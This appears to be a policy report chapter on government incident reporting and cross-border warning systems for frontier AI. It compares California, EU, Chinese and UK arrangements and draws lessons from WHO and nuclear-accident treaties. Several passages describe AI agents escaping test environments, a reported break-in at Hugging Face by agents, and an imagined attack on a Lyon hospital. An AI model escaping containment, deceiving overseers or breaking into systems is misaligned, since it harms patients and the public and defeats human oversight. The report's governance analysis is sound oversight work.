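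## How governments receive, share and act on warnings

A report of a serious incident is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. Suppose that in March 2027 agents built on an American frontier model escape from a test in San Francisco and disable a Lyon hospital's computers, and a patient suffers a serious injury. The developer, which also sells the model in Europe, would have to report the incident in both California and the EU, but the two reports would take quite different paths.

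### California, the EU and China

In California, the report would go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Under SB 53, the developer's report includes the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Staff must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. They may also forward a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

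SB 53 does not require the office to warn the French authorities, or even the hospital, and does not give it the power to order the developer to stop the agents or suspend the model. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report or breaks its own safety framework, but a court case would come long after the emergency.

In Europe, the report would go to the AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission, through that office, has been able to demand documents from the developer and run its own tests on the model. If the tests raise serious concern about a systemic risk, it can require safeguards. It can also restrict the model's sale, order its withdrawal, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission couldn't stop a test in San Francisco, but few developers would want to lose access to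 the European market.

If the incident involved a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, the report would go to a national market surveillance authority. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and tell the Commission immediately. If it restricts a system sold across the EU and neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the other member states must take matching measures. This is the only one of these procedures that automatically requires other countries to act on one country's warning, though it will rarely be used until the high-risk duties begin.

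China handles AI warnings mainly through its cybersecurity system. If a Chinese company's AI agents disabled a hospital in Chengdu, the hospital would report the attack to its supervising authority, and serious cases would go to the national internet regulator and the police. CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre, hosts the reporting website and helps to analyse attacks, but it does not order companies to close their services. Under a 2017 national plan, officials issue warnings in four colours, from blue to red, and the central government issues the most serious ones. The internet regulator and other authorities can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

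| | California | EU, general-purpose models | China, cybersecurity incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the report | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | The authority for that type of operator, with technical help from CNCERT/CC |
| Who else hears | Other state bodies and the federal government, if the office chooses | National authorities, where appropriate | Higher authorities, in serious cases |
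| Power to stop a service | None under SB 53 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Suspension by the regulator |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary | No routine publication of reports | Warnings, when officials issue them |

Organisations that run similar systems need warnings too. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told Chinese state media that industry bodies can pass on incident reports and official notices to security firms and their customers. Sharing reports this way, rather than keeping them confidential within government, would help other hospitals in Chengdu look for the same agents.

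Authorities sometimes stop AI services without any AI incident report. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority used data protection law to block DeepSeek's chatbot service, two days after asking how the company handled personal data. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its models, and the order could not remove the copies that people had downloaded.

### Missing powers in the United Kingdom

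The British government has a respected team for testing frontier models, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but little power to act on what the institute finds. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to restrict or halt deployment.

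AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The committee points out that AISI therefore has no guarantee of seeing a model before release, hearing about incidents, or getting a response when it disagrees with a company about safety. In August 2026, for example, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped an AISI test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). AISI could warn people, but it had no regulatory power to make Moonshot change the model.

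Two parliamentary committees had already raised the question of reporting. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask which reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and whether they were adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). Later that month the business committee invited four AI companies to give evidence. Its notice suggested asking whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and evidence that human control may be failing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

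None of these four events has to involve an injury, so the list is broader than California's and would almost certainly have covered the break-in. The last item would need a tighter definition, because one company might report every agent that ignored an instruction while another might report nothing.

A power to stop deployment would have limited reach because companies in the United States and China build most of the advanced models, and the committee acknowledges that these companies are outside British jurisdiction. A minister could not halt a training run in California, but keeping a faulty model out of British hospitals for two weeks while investigators examined it could prevent a good deal of harm.

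Officials with the power to suspend an AI system would often have to use it before they knew how dangerous the system was. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé call this an "evidence dilemma" in their OECD article, because conclusive data may arrive too late to prevent harm. A short suspension that lapsed unless officials could justify extending it could limit the harm from mistakes.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. The best argument for this order is that a British law could not directly control what American and Chinese companies do at home, but that is a weak reason to delay incident reporting. A company that already files reports with the EU could send copies to the British government with little extra work, and Britain could make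 this a condition of selling there without waiting for other countries.

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly concerns the computer systems behind essential services. Under the bill, officials could learn that a hospital's network had failed without learning that an AI developer had lost control of its agents. The government may still argue that the bill will help. The business committee announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would assess the bill's protections against evidence on, among other things, how companies report incidents.

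### What 24 countries have in place

Like many other countries, Britain watches for risks more than it collects reports. In a report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, Qiao and colleagues assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks. Thirteen were high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer.

The researchers used only public information, mainly laws, official announcements, standards catalogues and membership lists. For each country they answered 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had an official channel for AI incident reports, and recorded the document that supported each answer. Laws and institutions had to exist by 31 August 2026. Evidence of action, such as an investigation or an emergency exercise, had to date from January 2024 or later.

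The answers determined a tier from S (the highest) to D for each of 22 indicators. Qiao and colleagues describe countries in the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements". They did not calculate an overall score or rank the countries.

| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers | Minimum for the second tier, A |
|---|---|---|
| Risk monitoring | About two-thirds | An official body with the task, a risk report, and either regular publication or a warning |
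| Emergency response | About 40% | An emergency plan covering AI, an exercise or real response, and arrangements for coordination, review or recovery |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | A reporting channel, a formal duty to report, and a record of handling a specific incident |

These shares correspond to about 16, 10 and six of the 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

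The criteria explain part of the contrast between monitoring and reporting. A government can reach tier A for monitoring by giving an agency the task, publishing a risk assessment and issuing one warning. For reporting, it also has to impose a duty to report and show that it has dealt with a real incident. The British government could probably reach tier A for monitoring through AISI's work, but it could not do so for reporting without imposing that duty. A country can therefore rate well for monitoring even if no company has ever reported an incident to its government.

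Relying on public evidence probably widens the gap. Risk reports are easy to find because governments publish them, while incident files are often confidential. The researchers recorded "No" when they found no evidence, but they warn that an arrangement may still exist. A country that handled incidents well but secretly would look like one that did nothing. The criteria also don't measure how quickly a government reacts or whether its warnings are right.

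#### Why another count is shorter

Mengesha and colleagues count only three reporting laws, those of the EU, California and New York, while Qiao and colleagues find stable reporting arrangements in about six of 24 countries. Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the first paper counts laws and the second counts countries. Qiao and colleagues count EU regulations separately for France, Germany and Italy, and they may count state laws for the United States. By that method, the three laws would cover all 27 EU members and the United States. Four of those countries are in the sample, and they could make up most of the six or so with stable arrangements.

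The counts can also differ because many countries add AI to reporting systems they already have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls these "borrowed" channels. South Korea's general AI law creates no channel for serious incidents, but the country's 2026 financial-sector guidelines require companies to tell their financial supervisor immediately about an AI incident that risks becoming systemic, even if it has not happened yet. These reports go through the existing system for financial incidents. Qiao and colleagues could count such a rule because it explicitly mentions AI, while a list of AI incident laws would leave it out.

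Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of AI deployments fall outside any incident reporting framework, which is probably too strong if reporting channels built for other purposes count. India, for example, collects reports of some AI incidents through its cybersecurity reporting, and Israel does so through its privacy and money-laundering rules. These channels already have staff and legal powers. But a Korean bank supervisor who receives a report about a faulty language model may have no reason to tell the hospitals that use the same model.

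### Two older systems for warning other countries

In the Lyon example, the French authorities would at least hear from the hospital. If the agents had also left hidden access to computers in ten other countries, the developer might be the only one who knew. No AI treaty obliges the American government to warn those countries.

Governments have dealt with this problem in public health. Under the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, each country has a contact point that is available at all times. When a country learns of a worrying outbreak, it has 48 hours to assess it using four questions:

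- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

The theft of a frontier model's weights would meet a similar test, since it would be unusual and the thief could run the copy anywhere. A test for AI incidents would need to replace the question about travel and trade, perhaps with one about whether other countries use the affected model.

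The WHO can also act on unofficial information. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The next day they asked China to verify it, and China answered on 3 January. Under the rules, countries are supposed to give a first reply within 24 hours, but the WHO cannot punish a country that takes longer. It also depends on governments remaining members, and the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, left in January 2026.

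The international system for warning of nuclear accidents grew out of the Soviet Union's failure to warn other countries about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union made no public announcement for two days. By then, radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. That September, countries agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to tell others immediately, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident causes or may cause a radioactive release that could affect safety in another country. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and send further data as they become available.

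Warning systems for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks work better because outsiders can detect what a government hides. Radiation drifts abroad, and infected travellers visit foreign doctors. A stolen AI model leaves no such trace until somebody uses it, and even then the victim may not know which model was responsible. An AI convention would therefore need other sources of information, such as whistleblowers, outside evaluators and companies that notice attacks.

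Countries can practise before they agree on a treaty. Qiao and colleagues point to Polaris II, an exercise in April 2026 in which the WHO and several countries tested how information and staff would move during a major outbreak. A similar exercise for AI could begin by simulating an escape by AI agents and test whether officials in San Francisco know whom to call in Lyon.

### The proposals of 2026

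China has called for international mechanisms of this kind. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The chair's statement from the conference held there at the same time called for early warning, emergency response and "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms". Qiao and colleagues give a more practical list, including specialist contacts in each country, criteria for escalation and response deadlines.

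In September OpenAI proposed common measurements and incident protocols. Common measurements would help because a warning that a model is "dangerous" means little to a government that tests for different things. Incident forms also differ between institutions. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's form records details that identify the product, such as its serial number and software version, while the OECD's records kinds of failure, such as human error or misuse. A Japanese official who received only the European form might know which product had failed but have little idea what kind of failure to guard against.

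The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and the EU, to secure an agreement on AI called the Manchester Compact. The government summarised the core principle as humans always retaining control of AI systems (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

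The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Governments therefore cannot count on preventing every failure, which strengthens the case for warning arrangements.

The G20 has the right members for an agreement on frontier AI, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. The business committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention. A convention could create a duty to notify, though it would take longer and the countries with the most to disclose might not join. A list of contacts and a standard first message would be much easier to agree on in 2027.

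### Secrecy, rivalry and liability

Some secrecy is necessary. A detailed account of how agents escaped could help other people copy their methods, and a list of compromised hospitals would be useful to criminals. Cybersecurity teams already handle such information with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify how widely the recipient may share a message, and an AI warning could use the same labels. The first version of a warning would also need less detail than a full investigation, because other hospitals can search their own networks if they know what traces the agents leave, without knowing how the developer trained the model.

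Rivalry is harder to overcome, because a government that learns about a weakness in a rival's systems may prefer to exploit it. It may also keep quiet about its own failures to avoid revealing what its best models can do. The Straits Times reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, described Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cybersecurity model as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. An American warning that one of these models had escaped might confirm his fears, and he might not believe an assurance that its developer had contained it.

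The Cold War suggests that rivals can still agree on narrow warnings. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each had a strong interest in making sure the other did not mistake an accident for an attack. The United States and China would have the same interest if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid without instructions. A promise to share only incidents involving escaped agents or stolen model weights would therefore be more realistic than a promise to share all serious incidents.

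Practical cooperation can also happen without governments. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

Fear of being penalised discourages both countries and companies from giving a warning. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A country that expects the same treatment after an AI warning may wait until it is certain. Companies fear lawsuits, and contracts can make the wrong company liable. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy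 their systems. A deployer that has taken on this liability has a reason to stay silent, and often can't tell what went wrong inside the model.

A complete exemption from liability would be unfair to victims. American aviation has a better compromise. Courts may not use the official accident report in a claim for damages, but victims can use the factual evidence that investigators collected. Under a similar rule, victims in the Lyon hospital case could use the agents' logs in court, but not the authority's conclusions about the cause.
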